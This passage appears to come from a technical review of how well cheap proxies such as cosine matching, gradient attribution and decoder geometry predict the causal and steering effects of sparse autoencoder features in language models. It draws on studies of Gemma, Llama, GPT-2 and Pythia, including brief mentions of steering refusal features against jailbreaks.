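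The audit measured causal specificity by presenting one true feature alone, ablating its matched SAE feature, and dividing the drop in the corresponding output by the average change in the other outputs. If the target drops by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. Across the 44 matches, cosine similarity correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of specificity. Better matches were usually more specific, but 19 of the 44 had a specificity of exactly zero because the matched SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the audit doesn't report how the correlation treats these cases.

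Seventeen of the 19 belonged to the degraded SAE. According to the audit's abstract, up to 77% of features that pass a cosine threshold of 0.90 are inert in this way. But 17 is 77% of all 22 matches, and the text identifies only one of the 17 as above the threshold.

A second run with more reproducible settings gave lower rates of inert matches. Two of 22 matches above the threshold were inert in the good SAE, and 3 of 18 in the degraded one. Among matches that activated, the correlation between cosine and log-specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE (21 matches) and 0.471 in the degraded one (18 matches). The shortcut therefore seems less reliable in a degraded SAE, although each correlation comes from a single training run.

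The inert matches in the good SAE were almost perfect geometrically, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one decoder vector per line, and because its encoder passes only positive values, it activates for one feature in each pair and never for the other.

Ablating such a feature has no effect when the second member is present. But steering in the negative direction of its decoder vector raised the second member's output, with a specificity of 310 in one case and 203 in the other. An activation statistic correctly predicts that the ablation has no effect, but it would wrongly suggest that steering has none either. Attribution can handle both interventions because it includes the edit, which is zero for this ablation but not for steering.

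Evidence from a real model is very limited. The audit compared 83 hand-written concepts with a published GPT-2-small dictionary, using a lower cosine threshold of 0.5 because the true directions are unknown. Only seven concepts had a match above the threshold, and one of those matches was never active when its concept was present.

### Using gradients to search a dictionary

Several methods now use the gradient to search for features. GradSAE (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds the most influential features using both their activations and the gradient of the output. Multiplying a feature's activation by the slope along its decoder vector gives the attribution for ablation, apart from the sign. This kind of score suits finding features that contribute to the current output, but it is zero for every inactive feature, so it can miss features that would be useful for steering.

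*Decodability Is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to separate what a probe reads from what drives the model's behaviour. These can differ, as in the example with two equal coordinates, where the probe reads only the first but the output depends only on the second. Guo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a feature's activations need not predict its effect under intervention.

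Counting the features in a dictionary whose attribution exceeds some threshold, and calling them causal, requires a baseline because random directions also have nonzero attributions. In a space of n dimensions, the dot product of a gradient of length G and a random vector of length 1 has a standard deviation of G/√n. For the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, that is about G/60. Of 131,072 random vectors, about 350 would have attributions more than three standard deviations from zero.

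Two controls can supply the baseline. A random decoder keeps the activations but replaces the decoder vectors with random ones of the same length, to test whether the learned directions have more influence than arbitrary ones. A random encoder keeps the decoder vectors but makes the features active in the wrong places, to test whether it matters when each feature is active. The random encoder is useful only for ablation, because the attribution of steering with a fixed coefficient doesn't depend on activations. Even a count well above both baselines would only count predicted effects, and some of those predictions would turn out to be wrong when tested.

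### How much compute does a gradient save?

One backward pass per prompt scores every feature in the dictionary, so the 1,755 test prompts take 1,755 backward passes per model. Ablating each of the 131,072 features in the Gemma-2-9B dictionary separately on the same prompts would take about 230 million forward passes. Multiplying the gradient by all the decoder vectors adds about 470 million multiplications per token, roughly a twentieth of what the model needs to process one token. Guo and colleagues report that each of their analyses took at most about two hours of GPU time per model.

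This saving depends on using the same gradient for all features, which is also why the method fails for large edits. One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points along the edit. If the output is x² and the edit moves x from 1 to 3, the starting slope of 2 gives a predicted change of 2 × 2 = 4, while the average slope of 4 gives the correct change of 4 × 2 = 8. But the points along the edit differ for each feature, so each feature needs its own backward passes. With ten points per feature, a dictionary of 16,384 features and 100 prompts would take 16.4 million backward passes. That is more than the number of completions in the full steering sweep, although each pass would cover only a prompt and its answer.

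## Can cheap measures predict inconsistent effects and side effects?

Measures that take little compute can partly predict both inconsistent effects and side effects. Duan used them to rank features by how consistent their effects were across contexts and by how many other features they disturbed. Most of the rank correlations on held-out features were between 0.35 and 0.65. But the best measure differs between models, and in Gemma-2-2B his steering coefficient of 1 may have been too small for the measured effects to be informative.

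### Why a large effect may be useless

Suppose steering with a feature raises the logit of "France" by 5 in one context and the logit of "Japan" by 5 in another. The logit change has length 5 both times, so the feature has a large effect size, but nobody could use it to promote one particular answer. Real edits can be inconsistent too. In Nourbakhsh and colleagues' multiple-choice audit, single-feature edits moved the answer margin in mixed directions.

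A feature that pushes the output in a consistent direction may still change things it shouldn't. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified features involved in refusal to protect a model against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training). The model resisted more jailbreaks, but its performance fell on several benchmarks. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering to reduce social bias in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, which aggregate scores hid.

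*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steered a Llama model along three features at once with a coefficient of −10. Its two feature-based conditions damaged control tasks at rates of 20.8% and 12.5%, while random directions of the same length did no damage. The behaviour of single features didn't predict the effect of combining them.

### Measuring consistency and side effects

Let Δ_i be the list of logit changes that steering causes in context i, and let Δ̄ be the average of these lists over all contexts. Duan defines

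signed stability = average over contexts of cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

absolute stability = average over contexts of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

Signed and absolute stability are both 1 if every effect points the same way, but they differ when some effects are reversed. For example, if steering changes one token's logit by 2, 2 and −1 in three contexts, the average change is 1, and the cosines between each change and the average are 1, 1 and −1. Signed stability is then 0.33, and absolute stability is 1.

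Signed stability doesn't fall to zero when the effects are unrelated, because each effect is part of the average it is compared with. If n effects have equal lengths and are orthogonal, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their average, which is 0.14 for 48 contexts and 0.06 for 256.

For side effects, Duan uses a second SAE one to four layers further on. Using an SAE to measure what steering does inside a model was not new, as Chalnev and colleagues had done so in 2024. He takes a fixed panel of features that are often active there (1,024 of them in Llama) and counts those whose activation changes by more than 0.05. He then divides by effect size:

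collateral spread per unit effect = (average number of features disturbed) / (average length of the logit change)

A feature that disturbs 12 others with an effect size of 4 gets a score of 3. A feature that disturbs 10 others with an effect size of 2 gets a score of 5, so it counts as messier even though it disturbs fewer features.

The ratio still depends on the steering strength. In a test on GPT-2-small, doubling the coefficient from 0.5 to 1 raised the ratio from 0.76 to 1.71 for one group of features. If the effect size doubled, the number of disturbed features must have grown about 4.5 times, probably because many small changes crossed the 0.05 threshold. (The main results give 3.49 for the same group at a coefficient of 1, a discrepancy that Duan doesn't explain.)

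The count also treats every change as a side effect. If steering towards French activates a later feature for French words, that change counts as much as one to an unrelated feature for computer code.

### How good are the predictions?

Duan predicted these outcomes with ridge regressions on 300 features per model. His main set of predictors includes the decoder geometry, the vocabulary projection and which features are active together, but not activation strength. The first three columns of numbers give this set's correlations on held-out features.

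| Model | Signed stability | Absolute stability | Features disturbed | Average gain over frequency, eight outcomes | Average gain, five shared outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.554 | 0.552 | 0.556 | 0.390 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.193 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.451 | 0.48 |

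The gains are relative to activation frequency alone, which is a weak baseline. Its correlations with the three outcomes in the table lie between −0.06 and 0.14. The average gains over activation strength are smaller, at 0.249, 0.299, 0.182 and 0.386, in the order of the table.

The eight outcomes in each average differ between models. For the first three models, four of the eight are versions of stability. The Llama average includes only two of these, and it includes effect size, the easiest outcome to predict for Llama. The last column therefore averages the gains over the five outcomes that all four models share. The models rank in the same order on this average, so the choice of outcomes doesn't explain why Llama has the largest gain and Gemma the smallest.

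No single predictor is best everywhere.

| Model | Predictor | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | Features disturbed | 0.466 |
| Pythia-70M | Length of the vocabulary projection | Features disturbed | 0.391 |
| Pythia-70M | Crowding | Stability | −0.360 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder norm | Signed stability | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Length of the vocabulary projection | Features disturbed | 0.464 |
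| Llama-3.1-8B | Decoder norm | Signed stability | 0.366 |

Because these are the strongest of many correlations, they are probably somewhat too high, but chance alone can't explain them.

Crowded features disturbed more features in GPT-2 and had less consistent effects in Pythia. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features tend to need less steering in the Gemma-2 models. The features that are easiest to steer may therefore also have more side effects and less consistent effects, but these results come from different models, and nobody has tested ease of steering and these problems on the same features.

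In Llama, some of the predictive power comes from displacement, because longer decoder vectors give larger pushes, which move more of the later features past the 0.05 threshold. Decoder norm alone has a correlation of 0.414 with the number of features disturbed, and the length of the vocabulary projection also grows with the norm. Both predictors might work less well when steering with unit vectors.

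### What remains after controlling for effect size?

A feature's effects might look consistent only because they are large. To check this, Duan used linear regression to predict stability from effect size, steering coefficient and average activation, then tried to predict the variation the regression didn't explain. The steering coefficient was always 1, so only the other two variables affected the fit.

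| Model | Absolute stability, before | After | Signed stability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.490 | 0.590 | 0.490 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.396 | 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.358 | 0.290 | 0.447 | 0.366 |

The predictors keep most of their predictive power in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, they still rank features by signed stability slightly better than chance, but their numerical predictions are poor (R² = −0.17).

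The adjustment also changes which predictors matter in Llama. Three co-activation measures reach a correlation of 0.207 with the adjusted signed stability, compared with 0.148 for the five geometry measures. Measuring co-activation requires running the model on a corpus, so the predictors that take the least compute, which need only the weights, are less appealing here.

Duan made this adjustment only for stability. For side effects, he divides by effect size instead, which doesn't fully remove the influence of steering strength.

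### Choosing features on fresh contexts

In a more practical test, Duan checked whether the predictions help someone pick better features. He trained a regression on some of the features to predict a combined score that rises with absolute stability and falls with collateral spread per unit effect. He ranked the remaining features by predicted score, took a "clean" group from the top and a "messy" group from the bottom, and tried to match the groups on predicted effect size. He then steered with both groups on 512 new contexts in GPT-2 and Pythia and 256 in Gemma and Llama.

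The p-values in the table are adjusted with Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive among the eight comparisons. GPT-2's groups are based on decoder and encoder geometry alone, while the other groups are based on the main set of predictors.

| Model | Features per group | Stability, clean / messy | Adjusted p | Collateral spread per unit effect, clean / messy | Adjusted p |
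|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 32 | 0.610 / 0.538 | 0.00003 | 3.49 / 4.01 | 0.079 |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 / 0.803 | < 0.00001 | 0.682 / 0.707 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.38 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.55 | 0.209 / 0.281 | 0.0008 |

The clean group was better on both measures only in GPT-2, and the evidence on side effects is weaker. The unadjusted p-value for collateral spread was 0.020. It stays below 0.05 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, but not after the stricter Holm correction.

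The Pythia groups differed clearly in stability, but the attempt to match their effect sizes failed. The clean group's effects were 14% larger, which may explain part of the difference. The best evidence on side effects comes from Llama, where collateral spread was 26% lower in the clean group and the two groups had almost identical effect sizes (12.82 and 12.85).

In Gemma, the clean group's collateral spread was only 4% lower, and its effects were also slightly larger. Its collateral spread was almost the same as that of a random group (0.433 versus 0.434), so the regression helped to avoid the worst features but not to find unusually good ones. In GPT-2, the clean group had more stable effects than random features (a difference of 0.032, p = 0.004), but its advantage in collateral spread was uncertain (p = 0.082).

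When Duan moved from 32,000 to 128,000 features in Llama, the predictors still outperformed frequency by 0.420 and activation strength by 0.266 on average. But the clean group was no longer significantly better on either measure. Its collateral spread was 0.248, versus 0.293 for the messy group (p = 0.088), and its stability was 0.260, versus 0.222 (p = 0.081).

The gap in collateral spread shrank from 0.072 to about 0.046 in the wider dictionary, but this doesn't show that screening works less well there. Judging by the p-values, the standard error of that change is about 0.03, so it could easily be chance, and groups of 25 features are too small to tell. A selection based only on the vocabulary projection found more stable features in the wider dictionary (p = 0.012), but this was one of several selections tried, and its clean group again had somewhat larger effects.

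### Is a coefficient of 1 too small?

The low stability scores in Gemma and Llama may be partly due to Duan's weak steering. In Gemma, his push was only about 0.13% of the residual stream's length, based on the measurements in *Steering grids*. Khan and colleagues report a much shorter stream, with a length of about 75 at layer 22. Relative to that length, the push would be about 1.3%. It would be somewhat more at layer 12, where Duan steered, because *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the stream in this model gets longer with depth.

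Both percentages are small compared with those in other steering experiments. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests strengths from 0 to 100% of the activation's length in steps of 10%. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and a coefficient of 2 in a Llama model were both about 14% of the stream's average length, and they had similar effects. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also sets the strength as a fraction of the stream's length, which grows with model size.

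In exact arithmetic, a very small push would be the best way to measure the model's first-order response, but with a push as gentle as Duan's, rounding noise may be a problem. His average logit change in Gemma has a length of about 34 over a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.067 per token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If he ran Gemma in this format, a typical logit moved by about one rounding step.

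Several of his Gemma results would make sense if rounding noise dominated. The features' effect sizes hardly differ, and nothing predicts absolute stability. The clean group's signed stability is only 0.096, and unrelated effects would give about 0.06 if each feature was steered in all 256 contexts. Its absolute stability is higher, at 0.174, so in many contexts the effect pointed against its average. There must also be some real signal, because the predictors ranked features by signed stability with a correlation of 0.396.

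Llama is harder to judge. The push was roughly 2% to 6% of the stream's length, going by the decoder norms that Presa and Oliveira found one layer earlier and the stream length in *Steering grids*. Rounding noise doesn't grow with the norm, so the correlation of 0.727 between norm and effect size shows that Duan measured a real effect. But a stability of 0.22 means only about 5% of a typical effect's squared length lies along the feature's average direction. The other 95% could be noise or the model responding differently in each context.

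Repeating the experiment with larger coefficients would help show whether rounding noise is lowering stability. A real effect grows with the coefficient while rounding noise stays about the same, so stability should rise if noise is the cause. Duan varied the coefficient only in GPT-2, where stability stayed at 0.60.

The best coefficient may also differ between contexts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that the length of the stream varies much more from token to token in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. A fixed coefficient therefore changes the stream by a larger fraction in some Gemma contexts than in others. To first order, this affects the size of the effect but not its direction, so it should matter more for effect size than for stability.

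### Looking at the whole cloud of effects

A low stability score can mean that a feature's effects flip between two opposite directions, stay within a small set of directions, or differ in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to tell these cases apart.

FEGA takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active. In each one it runs the model from the SAE's full reconstruction and again from the same reconstruction without the feature, then subtracts the logits. The reconstruction error is the same in both runs, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The resulting lists of logit changes form a cloud with one point per context. FEGA scales every change to length 1 and looks for the following patterns, in this order:

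- **Ray.** The effects share one direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.80 between pairs.
- **Axis.** The effects lie along one line but point both ways.
- **Mixture.** The effects form a few separate clusters.
- **Low-dimensional.** A few directions account for most of the effects, or for most of the variation around their average.

If none of these fits, the analysis checks for partial matches and for signs of a diffuse cloud, whose effects spread over many directions. It classes anything left over as undefined. A pairwise cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a stability of about 0.90 on Duan's measure. None of his screening groups averaged that high, though Pythia's clean group came close at 0.879.

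Average effect size doesn't show whether a feature's effect is consistent. Imagine three features tested in four contexts. The first always raises "France" by 2.5. The second raises a different country by 2.5 each time. The third raises "France" by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. All three have an average effect size of about 2.5, but only the first reliably promotes "France". The second feature gets a low stability score, but the third gets a perfect one, so FEGA separately flags features whose effects vary a lot in size.

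The study uses three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where Duan also steered. It compares two kinds of features. "Value-like" features carry a fact, here the country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active on at least 90% of the examples in a task where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a random word or applying a rule about made-up creatures. The table leaves out 26 value-like features that form an axis or a mixture.

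| Features | Number analysed | Ray | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 74 (31.0%) | 159 (66.5%) |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 1,860 (24.1%) | 4,760 (61.7%) |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) | 277 (23.7%) | 441 (37.8%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 452 (25.8%) | 759 (43.4%) |

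Very few features of either kind have one direction that works in every context. Another 8,750 value-like features had too few usable contexts to analyse. The large undefined group also limits the conclusions, because "undefined" means only that no description fitted, and the effects may not be diffuse.

Pointer-like features can be very important to the model's performance even though their effects have no common direction. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to trigger words and the model has to output the right label. Ablating nine TopK features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A fixed steering vector can't reproduce the role of a feature that helps the model output the correct label, because the token it needs to promote changes with the prompt. The study found these features from their activations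 alone, so checking whether a feature stays active throughout a task whose answer keeps changing may be a low-compute way to predict inconsistent steering.

The difference between the two kinds of features is less certain than it looks in the table, because FEGA accepts features with as few as eight contexts and lets a low-dimensional pattern have up to eight dimensions. Eight completely unrelated effects always fit into eight dimensions, and they would pass all of the published thresholds for a low-dimensional pattern. Pointer-like features are active on nearly every example of their task, so they should rarely have so few contexts. Value-like features are more likely to have so few, which could inflate the share of them classified as low-dimensional. Counting only features with at least 32 contexts would remove most of any such inflation.

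Rounding could bias the results the other way. FEGA keeps any effect that isn't practically zero and scales it to length 1, so a context where ablation does almost nothing counts as much as one where it changes the answer. The study's validation check ran the model in bfloat16. If the main analysis did too, some of the weakest effects may be mostly rounding error, which would make a consistent feature look diffuse. The problem is probably smaller than in Duan's experiment, because the typical displacements Noël measured for ablation were several times larger than Duan's. Weighting each context by the size of its effect would show whether more features then qualify as rays.

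## When can a cheap measure replace the intervention experiment?

A proxy can replace the experiment for features that a researcher discards during a search, but not for the ones they go on to use. The compute saved depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the effect, and on how many features with large effects the researcher is willing to miss.

### What a correlation is worth in a search

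We call a feature strong if its effect is among the largest 10% in the dictionary. We assume that proxy scores and effects are jointly normal with correlation r, perhaps after taking logarithms, and that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Features with effect x then have proxy scores with mean r·x and variance 1 − r².

The average strong feature has an effect of 1.755. If r is 0.5, its expected proxy score is 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The cutoff for the proxy's top 30% is 0.52, so this feature has a 66% chance of making the shortlist. The average chance across all strong features is 65%.

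| Correlation r | Strong features found by testing the proxy's top 10% | Found by testing its top 30% | Share of features to test to find 90% of the strong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 43% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.73 | 49% | 85% | 37% |

The last row corresponds to decoder norm in Duan's Llama dictionary, where he steered with raw vectors. Crowding reached a correlation of about 0.5 in Gemma-2-9B and about 0.2 in Llama, in absolute value. These are rank correlations, which are slightly lower than r for normal data.

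Someone looking for a few features that steer well cares mostly about the success rate. When r is 0.5, about a third of the features in the proxy's top tenth are strong, compared with a tenth of features chosen at random.

Missed features matter in a safety audit. Khan and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use crowding to flag features that respond to small coefficients or are likely to have side effects. But with r at 0.5, testing the top 30% would miss about a third of the strong features, and finding 90% of them would require testing 60% of the dictionary. The very strongest features may also not fit the assumed normal distribution. In Noël's study, for example, the letter "k" feature had an effect 12 times the second largest.

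### Testing in two stages

A researcher can use a small random experiment to decide whether a proxy is good enough, then use the proxy to choose what to test next:

1. Measure the effects of a random sample of features.
2. Fit the proxy, or a combination of proxies, on part of the sample and check its correlation on the rest.
3. If the correlation is high enough, rank the remaining features.
4. Intervene on the leaders at the coefficient that will be used.
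5. Measure the best ones again on new prompts.

It helps to decide in advance what "high enough" means. Duan used a fixed rule in his screening test. He called a result strong if the features he predicted to be clean did better on both stability and side effects, partial if they did better on one, and weak otherwise.

In this example, the dictionary has 16,384 features and the pilot covers 300 of them. The researcher already knows the coefficient and needs 100 completions per feature, as in the refusal experiment by Khan and colleagues. About 1,638 features are strong, and the pilot should contain 30 of them. The table leaves out the 100 unsteered completions that all features share.

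| Plan | Completions | Strong features missed, r = 0.5 | Strong features missed, r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every feature | 1,638,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot, then the top 30% of the rest | 512,500 | About 560 | About 250 |
| Pilot, then the top 10% of the rest | 190,800 | About 1,090 | About 810 |
| 5,125 random features, no proxy | 512,500 | About 1,130 | About 1,130 |

Testing the top 30% saves about 1.1 million completions, or 69%. When r is 0.5, it finds about twice as many strong features as random testing does with the same number of completions.

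If the coefficient is unknown, the researcher can run all nine coefficients in the pilot and only the chosen one afterwards. This takes 752,500 completions, about 5% of the 14.7 million in the full sweep. But most of that reduction comes from dropping eight of the nine coefficients, which a researcher could do without a proxy.

A pilot of 300 features gives only a rough estimate of how many strong features the search will miss. If the correlation in the pilot is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.58, so testing the top 30% would find between 58% and 72% of the strong features.

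The second measurement in step 5 removes features that passed by chance. In pilot runs by Khan and colleagues, refusal rates varied by 3 to 4 points with prompt phrasing. If random variation has a standard deviation of 4 points, a feature with no effect has a 0.6% chance of appearing to raise refusals by at least 10 points. Among 4,825 shortlisted features, that could produce up to 30 false successes.

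Sometimes the proxy is unnecessary. Someone who needs only ten strong features will probably find them in the pilot. If the outcome is the change in next-token logits, testing the whole dictionary may be feasible. Testing 16,384 features on Duan's 48 contexts of 48 tokens would require 786,432 short passes, or about 38 million tokens. For a model with 2.6 billion parameters, that is roughly half an hour on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Proxies save more when the experiment involves generating text and paying a judge to rate it.

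### Learning a proxy from measured effects

A researcher can also train a model to predict the effects of steering. Chalnev and colleagues did this for SAE-Targeted Steering, a method for building steering vectors. They measure a vector's effect by how it changes feature activations in the text the model writes. They run the steered model's texts back through the model up to layer 12, where an SAE gives the average activation of each of its 16,384 features. They then subtract the averages for unsteered texts to get a list of effects, y.

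They then fit a linear map that predicts y from the steering vector x:

ŷ = xM + b

In Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 coordinates, so M has about 37.7 million entries. Column M_j contains the weights for predicting the change in feature j. The list b contains the part of the prediction that is the same for every vector.

The training set was 50,000 decoder vectors from a wider SAE at the same layer, each with its measured effects. If the team generated 896 texts per vector, as they did when measuring the smaller dictionary, this took 44.8 million texts. Measuring all 16,384 features directly would take about a third as many. Each prediction from the map takes only a single multiplication by M, so the map saves compute only if someone needs predictions for many further vectors.

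Chalnev and colleagues don't report the map's error on vectors outside the training set, so its accuracy as a proxy is unknown. The only evidence is indirect, from steering. To promote feature j, they scaled M_j to length 1 and subtracted Mb, also scaled to length 1. They tested these vectors on nine topics, such as weddings and London. A language model rated the text's relevance to the topic and its coherence, and the team rescaled both ratings to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. The table shows the average score at the best steering strength for each topic.

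| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of the matching feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference in average activation between prompts with and without the topic | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Pseudoinverse of the map | 0.120 | Not reported |

The map contains useful information. In the smaller model, the score for London rose from 0.006 with the decoder vector to 0.538 with the map. In the larger model, though, the difference in average activation beat SAE-Targeted Steering on four of the nine topics.

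The pseudoinverse result is a reason not to trust the map's predictions too much. This method solves for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising one feature and leaving the others unchanged. It should work well if the map is accurate, but it scored slightly below the plain decoder vector, possibly because the solution relies heavily on directions where the map predicts small effects. Small errors in M then become large errors in the vector.

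The map also can't show which features need the least steering. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each training vector until it raised the model's loss by 0.5, then rescaled it to length 1 for the fit. Vectors along sensitive directions needed a smaller displacement to reach that increase. The map therefore predicts effects at an equal increase in loss rather than at equal displacement. The original scaling factors contain the information about sensitivity, but measuring them requires steering with every vector.

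For features that aren't in the measured dictionary, the team used the map to find a single rotation that turns decoder vectors into better steering vectors. The rotated vectors averaged 0.312 on the same nine topics in Gemma-2-2B. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on a separate correction for each feature. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses the same kind of map to target several features at once.

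Researchers can also use measured effects to find related features that they would miss by comparing decoder vectors. In an early experiment on the first Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature and collected related ones by hand. They found eleven features, including "bride and groom" and "venue", only by looking for similar effects, and two, "parents" and "siblings", only by looking for similar decoder vectors.

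### When to check the proxy again

A correlation measured in one setting may not hold in another. The table gives examples for most of the changes that call for a new pilot.

| What changed | What happened | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its SAE | Crowding's correlation with the steering needed was −0.523 in Gemma-2-9B and +0.275 in Qwen3-8B | Khan and colleagues |
| Layer | In Gemma-2-2B, the same correlation was −0.512 at layer 22 and −0.125 at layer 24, among responsive features | Khan and colleagues |
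| SAE training method | Decoder norm correlated with effect size in the Llama dictionary but didn't vary in the other three | Duan |
| Dictionary width | Screening for side effects in Llama had p = 0.0001 with 32,000 features and p = 0.088 with 128,000 | Duan |
| Coefficient | Screening for side effects in GPT-2-small had p = 0.0006 at a coefficient of 1 and p = 0.20 at 2 | Duan |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, especially in the last two rows, where the groups contain only 25 to 32 features. But without a new check, a researcher can't tell whether a proxy has stopped working. In GPT-2-small, the stability advantage persisted at all three coefficients Duan tried, so changing the coefficient can affect one outcome and not another.

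Even a real intervention can be a poor proxy for the same intervention at another strength. In Khan and colleagues' wider Gemma-2-2B dictionary, the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1 predicted how much steering a feature needed, but the changes at 5 and −20 were not significant predictors. Similarly, attribution ranked features well for small displacements but not for large ones.

A new behaviour also needs its own pilot, and so does steering in the opposite direction. Khan and colleagues tested only whether positive steering increases refusals. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features did not increase refusals at any coefficient in the grid, but refusals fell substantially when these features were steered at −20. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the features do respond. But at +20, their classifier agreed with an independent judge on only 50% of completions, because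 broken, repetitive text contains no refusal phrases. If steering at −20 also broke the text, refusals would seem to fall whatever the feature represents.

Checking an existing proxy can take a smaller experiment than the original pilot. With 50 features, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.68. That is precise enough to show that the proxy still works, but not to estimate how many strong features it will miss. With one coefficient and 100 prompts per feature, the check takes 5,000 completions.

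### What a causal claim requires

Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how much evidence different claims about a feature need. They apply these standards to each claim separately, so a study can have strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits the feature | It fits selected examples that activate the feature | It predicts activation on new positive and negative examples | It also passes tests on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
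| The feature predicts an outcome | Correlation on the training data | Good predictions on held-out data, compared with a baseline | The predictions hold in new settings, with checks for confounding and data leakage |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Co-activation, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Tests with changed meanings, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways |
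| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities also tested | Matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Ranking features by a proxy doesn't meet the standard of evidence for a feature's role in the computation. A proxy that predicts the effects of held-out features has passed a test like the moderate one in the second row, but this shows only that the proxy is accurate on average. If its correlation with the measured effect is 0.5, about two thirds of the features in its top tenth aren't strong. Even moderate evidence for a particular feature's role therefore requires an intervention on that feature.

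Lamsiyah and colleagues use a toy model to show how a successful intervention can still mislead. The model has three coordinates and outputs the sum of the second and third. On input A the activation is (2, 0, 1), and on input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The third coordinate causes the whole difference. The first coordinate also differs between the inputs, but it does not affect the output.

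Suppose a researcher suspects the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies the part of A's activation that lies along it into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The edit took information from the first coordinate, which the model ignores, and wrote it into the second, which was zero on both inputs. The result seems to confirm that this direction carries the signal, even though the third coordinate, which the model actually uses, never changed.

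Attribution would lead to the same wrong conclusion about how the model works, even though its prediction is correct. The gradient of the output is (0, 1, 1) and the edit is (1, 1, 0), so the predicted change is exactly 1. Editing the first and second coordinates separately would reveal the problem, because the first has no effect and the second never differs between the inputs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues think attribution can help choose which connections between features to test, but that controlled experiments must follow, such as removing a component and restoring it. For a single feature, they also recommend using naturally occurring values, comparing the edit with random directions of the same length, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs.

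### Compared with choosing features by their top texts

A proxy often replaces manual selection rather than a full experiment. According to Khan and colleagues, people typically choose features by looking at the tokens that activate them most, then try different coefficients by hand. Those tokens can be misleading, as with the months feature that made the model write years.

Even a weak proxy can improve on that practice. Suppose the top texts show a feature's topic but are unrelated to the size of its effect. Among 100 features chosen this way, about 10 would be strong. Choosing from the proxy's top tenth would raise this to about 17 if the proxy's correlation with the effect were 0.2, and to about 32 if it were 0.5.

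Crowding doesn't show what a feature is about, but a researcher can use the top texts to collect features related to refusal and then test the most crowded ones first. Khan and colleagues measured their correlations on features preselected in a similar way. Ranking by crowding may help less within such a set than in a random sample, because features on one topic may differ less in crowding.

Checking the proxy first is essential, because its ranking can be worse than random. Among the Qwen features, testing the most crowded first would have meant testing many of the 15 unresponsive ones early. Khan and colleagues detected this reversal with only 113 features (p = 0.003).
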